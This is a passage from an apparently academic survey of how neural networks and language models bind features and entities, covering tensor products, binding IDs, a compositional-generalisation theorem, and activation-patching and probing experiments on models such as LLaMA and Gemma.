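The choice of role matters too. Suppose a network bound red to the role "colour" and square to the role "shape". Adding a blue circle would put red and blue together in the colour role and square and circle together in the shape role, so the record of which colour went with which shape would be lost again. Smolensky noted the same problem with the two-letter strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*: *ax* plus *by* equals *ay* plus *bx*, no matter how a network represents each letter in each position.

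Binding colour to shape also fails when two objects have the same shape. If the network binds both colours and sizes to *square*, the total for a large red square and a small blue square is the same as for a small red square and a large blue one. Even a perfect label for the kind *square* applies to both squares, so the role has to pick out a particular object, such as "the one on the left", as Treisman's object files do.

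Networks can learn something like a tensor product through training alone. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a small network to reverse lists of up to six letters. Half of the network turns the list into a single vector, and the other half writes out the reversed list from that vector. They then replaced the vector with a tensor product fitted to imitate it. When the roles were each letter's position counted from both ends, the network still wrote the whole list correctly at least 99.98% of the time. When all letters had the same role, so that the tensor product recorded the letters but not their order, the network did very badly.

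They found similar structure in seven language models. In one test, they changed the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" had the role of describing the object, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Their approximation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when they had fitted it only to sentences in which "scientist" had other roles. This is good evidence that the models don't use a separate direction for every pairing of a word with a role. It shows that the networks' vectors can have the form of a tensor product, but not that the networks compute one.

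### Tags in one vector and in many

A cheaper idea is to add a tag to each object's properties. Give the square the tag **s** and the circle the tag **t**. In a single summed vector, a red square and a blue circle become

(**red** + **s**) + (**square** + **s**) + (**blue** + **t**) + (**circle** + **t**),

and a blue square and a red circle become

(**blue** + **s**) + (**square** + **s**) + (**red** + **t**) + (**circle** + **t**).

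Both sums equal **red** + **blue** + **square** + **circle** + 2**s** + 2**t**. No choice of **s** and **t** can distinguish the two scenes, because the tags add the same total to both.

The same tags work well if each word has its own vector. The vector at "red" is then **red** + **s**, and the vector at "square" is **square** + **s**. A later layer can retrieve the square's colour by matching the tag at "square" to the same tag at a colour word. Language models are well suited to this because their attention mechanism compares the vectors at different positions and copies information between them. Researchers have found such tags in language models and call them binding IDs.

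An image embedding has to fit the whole picture into one vector, so additive tags can't record which colour goes with which shape. The model needs to combine colour and shape in some other way, such as multiplying them, before it produces the embedding. Most image models have separate vectors for different patches of the picture in their earlier layers, so a model could represent the pairing there and lose it in the embedding.

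The same constraint can apply to language models. McCoy and colleagues studied the vector at the full stop after a sentence, where information about the whole sentence seems to collect. If a later layer used only that vector, additive tags would be no more useful than they are in an image embedding.

### How binding could mislead a search for features

Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed proposals for how networks might combine features and asked how each would affect the tools researchers use to find them. They describe their arguments as conjectural, and most concern idealised networks.

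One proposal, *additive matrix binding*, represents two objects **x** and **y** as

**r** = A**x** + B**y**,

where A and B are fixed matrices that turn vectors in different directions. If the first object is red, it contributes A**red**, and if the second is red, it contributes B**red**, so swapping the colours changes the total. A readout can check whether the first object is red by taking the dot product of **r** with A**red**. The scheme needs no extra dimensions, but it doubles the number of directions in the same space, which increases interference. Longer lists make this worse. Attention layers do something similar when they copy information from one word to another.

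Additive matrix binding is closely related to the tensor product. McCoy and colleagues' approximation can shrink the tensor product's grid to a shorter vector by taking weighted sums of its entries. Each role then acts as a fixed matrix applied to the filler, as in additive matrix binding, so their results are evidence for both schemes.

If a network binds in this way, a sparse autoencoder will probably find two entries for every concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these entries *echo features*. One might be for an elephant that comes first and the other for an elephant that comes second. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network has no general elephant signal, even though both entries come from a single elephant vector and two matrices.

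Echo features could also make a direction good for predicting behaviour but bad for controlling it. Suppose one layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's vector to each word's vector. A probe for toxic language might learn to read that copy, because it is a good predictor of whether the text is toxic. But the model's choice of next word might depend much more on the current word's own toxicity, which is represented along a different direction, so removing the copy would have little effect on the model's output.

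A search can miss binding tags entirely. A tag only has to match the tag on its partner and differ from the others, so its direction might be effectively random from one text to the next. A probe or sparse autoencoder would then find no fixed direction that represents the tag.

The problem with tensor products is the number of combinations. If *m* features can each combine with any other, there are *m*² possible products, and an autoencoder will find only the common ones. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might both be common enough to find while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

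Products of words and topics might also explain some oddly specific entries, such as one for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in text about poetry. Till attributed similar entries for "the" to the autoencoder's preference for sparsity. But if a network does multiply words by topics, these entries correspond to directions it uses, and Till's proposed penalty on similar entries would remove real structure. We can't tell from the entries alone which explanation is right.

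### What new combinations require

A good code should also handle new combinations, such as a tiny elephant when every elephant in training was large. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) works out what an image model's embeddings must look like to do this perfectly.

They assume that each picture has one value for each of *k* concepts, such as kind and size. With *n* values per concept, there are *nᵏ* combinations. The image model stays fixed while linear readouts learn each concept from some of the combinations. The three requirements are:

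- *Divisibility*: for every combination, there is some point in the embedding space where the readouts give exactly that combination.
- *Transferability*: whichever permitted training set the readouts learn from, they classify every combination correctly, including those they never saw.
- *Stability*: readouts that learn from different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The main result covers *k* concepts with two values each. The readouts are trained in the usual way, by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts weights step by step to make the correct answers more probable. The result has two versions, which permit different training sets. The first allows any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The second uses only 1 + *k* combinations, an anchor and *k* others that each differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, the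 training sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively.

If all three requirements hold in either version, each embedding must be a sum of vectors, one per concept, and changing one concept must shift the embedding at right angles to the shift from changing any other.

Overlapping shifts can cause errors. In a small example, a tiny mouse is at (0, 0). Changing the mouse to an elephant adds (1, 0), and changing tiny to large adds (0.6, 0.8), so the two shifts overlap by 0.6. A tiny elephant is at (1, 0), a large mouse at (0.6, 0.8) and a large elephant at (1.6, 0.8).

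Suppose a readout for kind learns from the two mice and the large elephant. Gradient descent moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Here that boundary lies halfway between the large mouse and the large elephant, where the first number is 1.1. The tiny elephant's first number is 1, so the readout classifies it as a mouse. If changing tiny to large added (0, 1) instead, the boundary would be at 0.5 whichever three animals the readout learned from, and the readout would classify all four correctly.

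The general proof uses the same widest-gap boundary. In the smaller training sets, if the anchor is a mouse, exactly one example is an elephant, so that elephant must lie at the edge of the gap. Every combination is the only elephant or the only mouse in some permitted set, and stability makes the boundary the same for all sets. So every combination lies at the edge, and the readout for kind has one value for all elephants and another for all mice, whatever their other properties.

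The widest-gap boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the lone elephant and the region spanned by the mice. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must end at the mouse that matches the elephant in everything but kind. Changing the kind therefore always shifts the embedding by the same vector, so the embedding is a sum of one vector per attribute. Changing the size leaves the reading for kind unchanged, so the shift for size must be perpendicular to the shift for kind.

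Conversely, in the same setting, embeddings with these two properties meet all three requirements. Any set of more than half the combinations includes two that differ only in kind, and one such pair is enough to determine the boundary.

Uselis and colleagues also proved that *k* concepts need at least *k* dimensions. Three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. The number of values per concept doesn't affect this minimum, because sizes from tiny to huge can all lie along one line. But if every readout must give one fixed score for a match and another for any mismatch, *k* concepts with *n* values each need at least 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions. Four concepts with 64 values each then need 253 dimensions instead of four.

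This can be compatible with superposition, because superposition relies on most features being absent at any one time, whereas the theorem requires every combination of every concept to work. A network might keep nearly perpendicular directions for properties that often vary independently, such as kind and colour, while the directions for rarer properties overlap.

### How strict the theorem is

The exact right angles depend on stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. If the overlap in the elephant example were 0.12 instead of 0.6, the boundary would be at 0.62 and the readout would classify the tiny elephant correctly. With shifts of equal length, this readout fails only when the overlap exceeds 0.5. Smaller overlaps still break stability, because the boundary moves to 0.5 with other training sets.

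Without stability, classification can be perfect even if the embeddings aren't sums of one vector per concept. In one artificial example, linear readouts classified every combination correctly, although such sums explained only 32% of the variation in the embeddings. The theorem also assumes that researchers retrain the readouts on many different training sets, while in practice a company trains an image model once on a single large dataset. A model can therefore fall well short of the theorem's ideal and still handle many new combinations.

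Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing models come. They tested the CLIP and SigLIP model families, which learn to match pictures with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from pictures alone. One dataset contained computer-generated animals with different backgrounds, sizes and textures. The others contained simple shapes and photographs of real objects.

They estimated a vector for each value, such as "large", by averaging the embeddings of all pictures with that value. They then rescaled the embeddings so that a few strong directions couldn't dominate, and measured how much of the variation the sums of the value vectors explained.

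| Measurement | Trained models | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation that a sum explains | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Average overlap between directions for different concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |

The trained models beat the baseline on every dataset but fall short of 1, the score for a perfect sum. Their overlaps are small but probably not negligible, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

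They also trained readouts on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others. Models whose embeddings were closer to sums did better on the unseen combinations in all three datasets. The theory predicts this, but better training could also improve both scores without one causing the other.

### Elephants again, and two objects at once

The theorem has a consequence for the elephant argument that Uselis and colleagues don't draw. If kind and size can combine freely, the shift from mouse to elephant must be at right angles to the shift from tiny to large. If the same is true of all fifty attributes in Bushnaq's example, the shift from mouse to elephant must be at right angles to all fifty attribute directions, so it can't be made entirely of those directions. The animals would then need a separate label outside the attribute space.

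This inference depends heavily on the assumption that attributes combine freely. If every attribute can combine with every kind, the readouts must distinguish chanind's elephant and rabbit, which have identical attributes. That alone requires a label, and the theorem adds only that the label should be at right angles to the attributes. A network that almost never encounters an elephant without a trunk may not need to separate elephants from trunks. Its elephant signal could be independent of size and colour but closely tied to trunks.

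Small overlaps between pairs of directions don't show that a label exists either. Bushnaq's elephant vector overlaps each attribute by only 0.14, not much more than the averages in the table. But if the fifty attributes are perpendicular, the squares of those overlaps add up to 1, so the attributes account for the whole vector and leave nothing over for a separate label.

Besides the kind of animal, the dataset varied only background, size and texture. If each of these were a single direction that overlapped an animal's direction by 0.12, together they would account for about 4% of the squared length of the animal's direction. So these models probably represent an animal's kind largely apart from its size, texture and background. The representation of the kind could still be just a sum of representations of the trunk, ears and other body parts, because the dataset didn't vary those separately.

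The theorem concerns reading attributes, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out how attributes bind to objects. It assumes that a picture has one value for each concept, but a picture of a red square and a blue circle has two colours. A code can have both properties they derive for single objects and still give the same total for the two scenes at the start of this section.

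A network can keep objects apart and still handle new combinations if it treats "colour of the first object" and "colour of the second object" as different concepts. Additive matrix binding does this, because the first object's matrix A and the second object's matrix B turn **red** into two different directions, A**red** and B**red**. Each object's own vector can still be a simple sum, so a new combination such as a tiny pink elephant can be built from existing vectors, and the matrices keep its colour apart from the mouse's. A language model can use a simpler method, leaving the elephant and the mouse in separate vectors and adding a tag to each.

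## Experiments that swap binding tags inside language models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found binding IDs in language models by editing activations. Their main model, LLaMA-30B, is now several generations old, and later work that builds on their experiments has revised the account of what a binding ID contains.

In the main task, a model read that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then had to name Bob's city. The model could have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt states where this Bob lives, so the model has to record the pairing of Bob with Thailand in its activations as it reads.

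The hypothesis was that each activation is the sum of a content vector and a tag. The first pair would be **Alice** + **s** and **France** + **s′**, and the second would be **Bob** + **t** and **Thailand** + **t′**. The tags **s** and **s′** can be different vectors, as long as later layers treat them as a match.

### Replacing and moving single words

If this is right, the activation at "France" contains nothing about Alice except the tag. Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on a second text about other people and countries, and replaced the activation at "France" with the one at the second text's first country. They held the activations at the other words fixed, so the edit couldn't spread through the text. If the new country was Italy, the model placed Alice in Rome and still placed Bob in Bangkok. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model gave the new person the new country's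 capital, and its answers about Alice were spread about evenly over the options. They call this property *factorizability*.

Half of this separation is guaranteed because these models read from left to right, so the activation at "Alice" can't contain a country that appears later in the sentence. The result for the country is informative because the activation at "France" could have contained information about Alice. If it had, a country copied from a text about someone else would have failed to attach to her.

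The model might also have paired words by position, since Alice is closer to France than to Thailand. Because of how these models encode position, researchers can change a word's apparent position without changing its content. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries. If the model paired words by position, each swap would have reversed its answers, but moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person the question named. They treated this as a general bias and corrected for it.

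### Swapping the tags themselves

These tests move whole activations. To move only a tag, Feng and Steinhardt had to isolate it, which they did by averaging:

1. They ran the model on 500 texts with random names and countries, and subtracted the average activation at the first country from the average at the second. The content cancels out, because the countries are random, and the difference between the tags, **t′** − **s′**, remains.
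2. In a new text, they added this difference to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second. Each country kept its content but received the other's tag.
3. In a separate test they did the same to the names, using the difference between the names' tags, and in another they edited names and countries together.
4. They asked about each person and scored the answers against the original text.

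They call this a *mean intervention*. Suppose for simplicity that a tag is a single number, 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The table shows the tags after each edit and the accuracy measured in LLaMA-30B.

| Edit | Tags on Alice, Bob | Tags on France, Thailand | Match for Alice | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | France | 0.99 | 1.00 |
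| Swap the countries' tags | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Thailand | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Thailand | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | France | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy fell to near zero because the model gave each person the other's city. If it had just lost the pairing, it would still have been right half the time, because the scoring compares only the two candidates in the text. Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, so the edits weren't simply damaging the activations. Using random vectors of the same length instead left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

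The swap also changes answers that require another step of reasoning. In a harder version, the prompt also included the colour that the person living in each city likes, such as tan for Paris and rust for Edinburgh, and the model had to name the colour Elizabeth likes. Without a swap, LLaMA-65B was right 73% of the time about the first person and 79% about the second. After either swap it was right 24 to 28% of the time, about what we would expect if nearly every answer flipped.

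The method also worked for three-part facts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts." Accuracy fell to 0.03 or less after one swap and returned to at least 0.99 after both swaps, whichever part the question asked for.

### How general the tags are

LLaMA-13B can use tags that ordinary texts may never produce, provided they are different enough from each other. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs' tags and then gave the pairs new tags, chosen from a plane that contains the differences between the usual first, second and third tags. Accuracy was near 50% when the new tags were close together and high when they were far apart, even outside the region between the usual ones. Random directions didn't work, which suggests that the model reserves a particular subspace for tags.

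Binding tags from one kind of text also work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in texts about three people and replaced them using differences measured on other tasks. Chance accuracy on these texts is 0.33.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy on people and capitals |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL (all the names come before all the countries) | 0.87 |
| FRUITS (people and foods they like) | 0.80 |
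| SHAPES (coloured shapes) | 0.71 |
| BIOS (people and short biographies) | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The result for PARALLEL shows that a tag does more than mark which sentence a word is in. The result for BIOS is weak, probably because each biography is about a sentence long and the method is meant for one-word attributes.

The SHAPES row is the most interesting one for entities and attributes. Its texts stated the colour of each shape, and the question named a colour and asked for the shape, so colours took the place of the people. A tag difference measured on colours can therefore distinguish people, though less reliably than one measured on names. Tags do not seem to mark the difference between a thing and a property.

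Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, and the swaps worked better in larger models. Small networks trained from scratch can also learn to bind entities to their attributes.

Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism, which they call *direct binding*, in a multiple-choice task. Tulu-13B, a model with extra training in following instructions, had to classify film reviews by choosing a letter. The options came before the review, for example C for negative and A for positive. Feng and Steinhardt made a second text with the letters exchanged, and copied only the activations at the end of each option from it into the first. If the model used tags, this should have changed nothing, because "negative" and "positive" came in the same order in both texts. Instead, it almost completely changed which letter the model chose, so the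 activation at the end of "Negative" must have contained the letter itself.

Direct binding may explain how models represent "a tiny pink elephant" better than tags do, because the activation at "elephant" can contain the adjectives, just as the activation at "Negative" contained its letter. None of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks pairs a noun with the adjective in front of it, so their results don't show whether models use tags at all for such phrases.

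### What a tag contains

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that tags differ mainly by order of mention. Their texts described seven boxes with one object in each, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In Llama 2 7B, they examined the activation at the box's letter in the question and found a direction along which the activation moved steadily from the first box mentioned to the last.

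Pushing the activation for Box Z one step along that direction made the model answer "stone". Two steps made it answer "map", and further steps moved the answer down the list. Some steps repeated an answer or skipped one, as we would expect if each place in the order covers a range of values.

This direction encodes order of mention rather than position in the text. Adding filler words at the start, which shifts every later word, had almost no effect on the value along it. The signal was also nearly as strong in texts that only described the objects and boxes as scattered around, without putting anything in a box, so it marks a box as, say, the second one mentioned whether or not the box has any contents. Dai and colleagues call this signal an *ordering ID*. Models could use it to pair things by matching their places in the order, though this becomes unreliable in long lists.

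Dai and colleagues edited only the question, so their results don't show how a model records the pairing while it reads the passage. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model might then be asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

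On Prakash and colleagues' account, the model gives separate ordering IDs to the characters, the containers and the drinks. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where they serve as an *address*, and to the end of the question, where they serve as a *pointer*. Attention connects the two copies because they match, and this retrieves the drink's own ordering ID, "second drink". That ID then serves as the pointer for another search, which retrieves the word "coffee". They call each of these searches a *lookback*.

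Their best evidence for the step in between comes from patching. They took a second story, which has different drinks and mentions Carla and the cup first, so its right answer is the first drink, "tea". They then copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the original run of Llama-3-70B. Copying it at layers beyond 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The obvious explanation is that the activation at those layers encoded "first drink", which in the original story is beer.

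Similar edits located the IDs of the characters and containers at the words that name them in layers 20 to 34, and the copies of those IDs at the words for the drinks in layers 33 to 38. If a story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model seems to use another lookback to fetch information about Carla, probably her ordering ID.

A single number per entity can't distinguish between several attributes of the same entity. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, then Austin and Berlin both belong to the second person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activations at such words form a rough grid. One axis is the order of the people and the other is the order of the relations, so Austin is at (2, 1) and Berlin at (2, 2).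 Shifting the relevant activation in the question along the relation axis lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of its neighbour. The grid gives "where the second person lives" its own position, much as additive matrix binding gives "colour of the second object" its own direction.

The relation axis reflects more than a count. Relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates, and when the researchers shuffled the facts about the later people, the coordinates still followed the order in which the text first introduced each relation. One grid may not serve every topic. A grid fitted to one topic often predicted the order poorly in another until the researchers shifted the activations to align the two. Because they computed a separate shift for each cell, some improvement was almost inevitable.

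### Reading facts out through the tags

If tags record which words belong together, researchers should be able to extract a model's record of a text without asking the model any questions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool for this, the *propositional probe*. Each of their texts gave the country, favourite food and occupation of two people. Simple probes first detect the names, countries, foods and occupations in the activations. The tool then assigns each country, food or occupation to the name with the closest tag.

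An ordinary probe tests only a proposition that researchers chose in advance. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, the binding subspace partly relaxes this limit, because researchers can combine probes for people and for countries to get propositions about who lives where. The tool can still find only words on its lists, such as 16 countries and 14 occupations.

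The hard part was finding the tag subspace, because averaging gives only the differences between a few tags. Feng and colleagues moved the tags of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess. They then pushed the two names apart along a direction **x** and the two countries apart along a direction **y**, and measured the average probability of the right answer, F(**x**, **y**). With no push, F is 0.5. It should rise only if the model compares **x** with **y** when it matches names to countries, so for small pushes

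F(**x**, **y**) ≈ 0.5 + **x**ᵀH**y**,

where H is a matrix of second derivatives. The directions on which H has the strongest effect make up the tag subspace.

In Tulu-2-13B, 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap tags. Feng and colleagues computed H from texts about two people, but the swaps also worked with a third. For comparison, they used a standard method to train a subspace directly on swaps between two people, but that subspace failed to exchange the second and third. This suggests that H captures something the model uses generally, although the similarity scores from H didn't clearly separate the second person from the third.

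In the results below, "exact" is the share of texts with all six facts right. "Overlap" is the number of facts in both the tool's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Text | Exact: probe | Exact: asking the model | Overlap: probe | Overlap: asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple template | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short story | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
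| Story in Spanish | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the tag subspace with a random one, the overlap on the simple template fell to 0.33. A tool that found every word but assigned half of them to the wrong person would get the same score, because three facts would appear in both its list and the correct list, out of nine that appear in either. A bag of concepts, which records the words but not whom they describe, therefore scores roughly 0.33 on this test, and the tags account for the rest of the score.

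Many of the errors on the stories came from recognising words. The word probes found the right set of names in 99% of the stories, countries in 92%, foods in 85% and occupations in 88%. If their errors were independent, all four probes would be right in about 68% of the stories. Pairing errors would then account for the smaller drop from 68% to 55%.

The last row of the table shows that a model's representations can't reliably be inferred from its answers. When told to answer the opposite, the model nearly always got some facts wrong, but its activations still contained the correct pairings.

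Stereotypes affected the binding tags. Feng and colleagues used texts that specified the gender of people such as a nurse and a CEO. Their tool was less accurate when the genders went against the stereotype, though it was less biased than the model's answers. Dai and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their grid and got an accuracy of 0.95 for stereotypical pairings and 0.94 for the others. Part of the earlier gap may therefore have come from noise in how the tags were measured.

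A tool for monitoring binding has to read the part of the activation that contains it. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested a small subspace that other researchers had proposed for monitoring models, in which each direction corresponds to a word in the model's vocabulary. In three recent models, probes on the full activation could identify who did what to whom almost perfectly, but probes on this subspace did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size. Removing the subspace's ten most active directions damaged binding specifically in only one of the three models. Being the one who acts differs from being the first one mentioned, but the result fits the idea that models represent the content of words largely separately from the relations between them.

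### Is a place in the order an identity?

One objection to treating these results as evidence about entities is that a tag like "second person mentioned" only marks a position in the current text. If the next text mentions Bob first and Alice second, the tags will follow that order. The ordering signal for empty boxes supports this objection. The transfer between tasks does too, because a tag that works for both a colour and a person can't identify either.

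*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when the contents of boxes change, the models it tested tend to gather the relevant statements once a question requires them, instead of keeping a running record of every box. Treisman's object files are also temporary, but the visual system updates them as an object changes, whereas the tags look more like numbers on the entries in a list.

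Some evidence suggests that a tag stays with an entity when the text refers to it in different words, at least within one passage. Feng and colleagues examined texts that introduce two people and then call them "the former" and "the latter". Each phrase had the same tag as the person it referred to, whichever phrase came first. If tags simply counted mentions, the phrases would have had new ones. This evidence is thin, since it consists of similarity plots for two example texts. The same study also found that the tag subspace is partly sensitive to the order of names and attributes, and that the tool did badly when the text nested one pair inside another.

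When Alice is given Bob's tag, the model still finds her by name when asked about her, and only the city it assigns to her changes. This is the best reason not to call a tag an identity, since a model that identified Alice by her tag would now treat her as Bob. The content vector identifies Alice, and the tag links her to other things in the text.

The objection is right about identity, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for binding, which needs only temporary numbers. The experiments also establish one kind of separation from attributes. The model encodes which pair a word belongs to separately from what the word means, and researchers can change either without changing the other. The same vector for France can go with any person, so the model doesn't need a separate feature for every combination of person and country, as Fodor and Pylyshyn worried networks would.

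But every swap could give the same result whether the content vector for *elephant* is a label or a sum of attributes. In "the elephant is pink and the mouse is grey", a model could add a tag to Bushnaq's fifty-attribute elephant as easily as to a random vector. The experiments also don't show whether models represent known individuals separately from their attributes. Alice and Bob are not specific people, so the model has no stored facts about them to represent separately.

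## How language models keep track of many entities at once

Most experiments on binding tags used texts about two or three people, where a model only needs to record that Alice came first and Bob second. Longer lists are harder. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested 29 open models on lists that paired each name with a task, and measured the list length at which recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. That length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the longest list tested. Model size alone doesn't explain the range. Models in the older Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion reached 24.

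These scores don't show how a model finds the right item in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied that in *Mixing Mechanisms*, using nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their lists had up to 20 groups of two or three items, such as a person and a drink. They wrote ten tasks of this kind and ran two of the models on all ten.

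### Three routes to the same answer

Suppose a text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe three ways in which a model could find "tea":

- *Positional retrieval*: the model works out that the question concerns the fourth group and fetches the fourth item.
- *Lexical retrieval*: the model uses "Tim" itself as the search key and fetches the item stored with that name.
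- *Reflexive retrieval*: the model has already picked up a pointer to "tea" and follows it back to that word in the list.

All three kinds of retrieval lead to the same answer, so the model's answer alone can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore wrote a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about what Ann loves. They ran the model on this text, took the activation at the last word of the prompt, and copied it into the run on the first text, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. With the copied activation in place, each kind of retrieval would produce a different answer.

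| What the model uses from the copied activation | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| "Second group" | jam |
| "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing | tea |

A model that reads from left to right needs something like reflexive retrieval for some questions. Suppose a text says that Tim loves tea, and the question is "Who loves tea?" The activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later, but the activation at "tea" can contain a pointer to Tim. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can retrieve that pointer from the first "tea" and follow it back to "Tim".

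"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the copied activation in the table might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text never mentions. Copying the activation at the usual layer did not make Gemma 2 2B answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The activation at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text. The result at the later layer rules out the alternative that the model never gives an answer that is missing from the text.

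### Order at the ends of a list, content in the middle

In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that matched none of the three predictions were items near the position it indicated, which suggests that the model had only approximate information about position.

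The other two signals are sharper, and their importance depended on where the answer stood within its group. The models relied mainly on lexical retrieval when the answer came last. When it came first, they relied on reflexive retrieval, as left-to-right reading would require. The weakness in the middle of the list seems to result more from the number of groups than from the length of the text, because padding shorter lists with filler until they were as long as a list of 20 changed the results only slightly.

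Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the signals in a formula for the score of the item in group *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, with a width σ that depends on *p*. Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional signal therefore adds a hump that spreads over neighbouring groups, while the lexical and reflexive signals each add a spike at one group. The weight of each spike also depends on which group it is at.

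They ran patched versions of a task about musicians on Gemma 2 2B, covering all 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r*. They fitted the formula to some combinations and tested it on others. The formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that put all its weight on group *p* scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely, because putting all the weight on one group scores very badly when that group is wrong.

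| Formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Each data point is an average over 150 patched runs, so the formula describes typical behaviour and may not match what the model does with a particular text.

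### The entity's own content as a key

Lexical retrieval needs no binding ID because the activation at "ale" contains a copy of "Ann", and a question that mentions Ann already includes that name as the key.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B. On questions suited to lexical retrieval, they blocked attention from the item named in the question to every item in the list, at every layer. The model still answered 90% correctly, so the key must have come from the word in the question. On questions that need reflexive retrieval, they blocked only attention to the earlier mention of the same word and the token after it, over a few layers, and accuracy fell to 6%.

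Feng and Steinhardt, by contrast, could move the activation at "France" into a text about other people without carrying over its link to the original person. Two features of their experiments probably explain the difference. The original person's name didn't appear in the new text, so a key made from it would match nothing, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models fall back on position when that happens. Also, in a list of two people, each person is at one end, where position has the strongest effect. Swapping the tags could then reverse nearly every answer even if copies of the names stayed where they were.

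A key made from an entity's own content might identify that entity outside the current text, unlike a tag that marks it as the second person mentioned. As with the tag swaps, though, the results don't show whether that content is a label for the entity or a sum of its attributes.

### Two signals in the same attention heads

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found both lexical and positional retrieval in the same *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in a text to another. A head computes a *query* vector **q** at the position it is writing to and a *key* vector **k** at each position it could read from. It reads mostly from positions where the dot product of **q** and **k** is large.

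To find the part of this comparison that concerns order, they multiplied every number in the query by every number in the key. They averaged the resulting grids over pairs whose places in the list matched, and subtracted the average over pairs whose places did not:

ΔC = E[**qk**ᵀ | same place] − E[**qk**ᵀ | different place].

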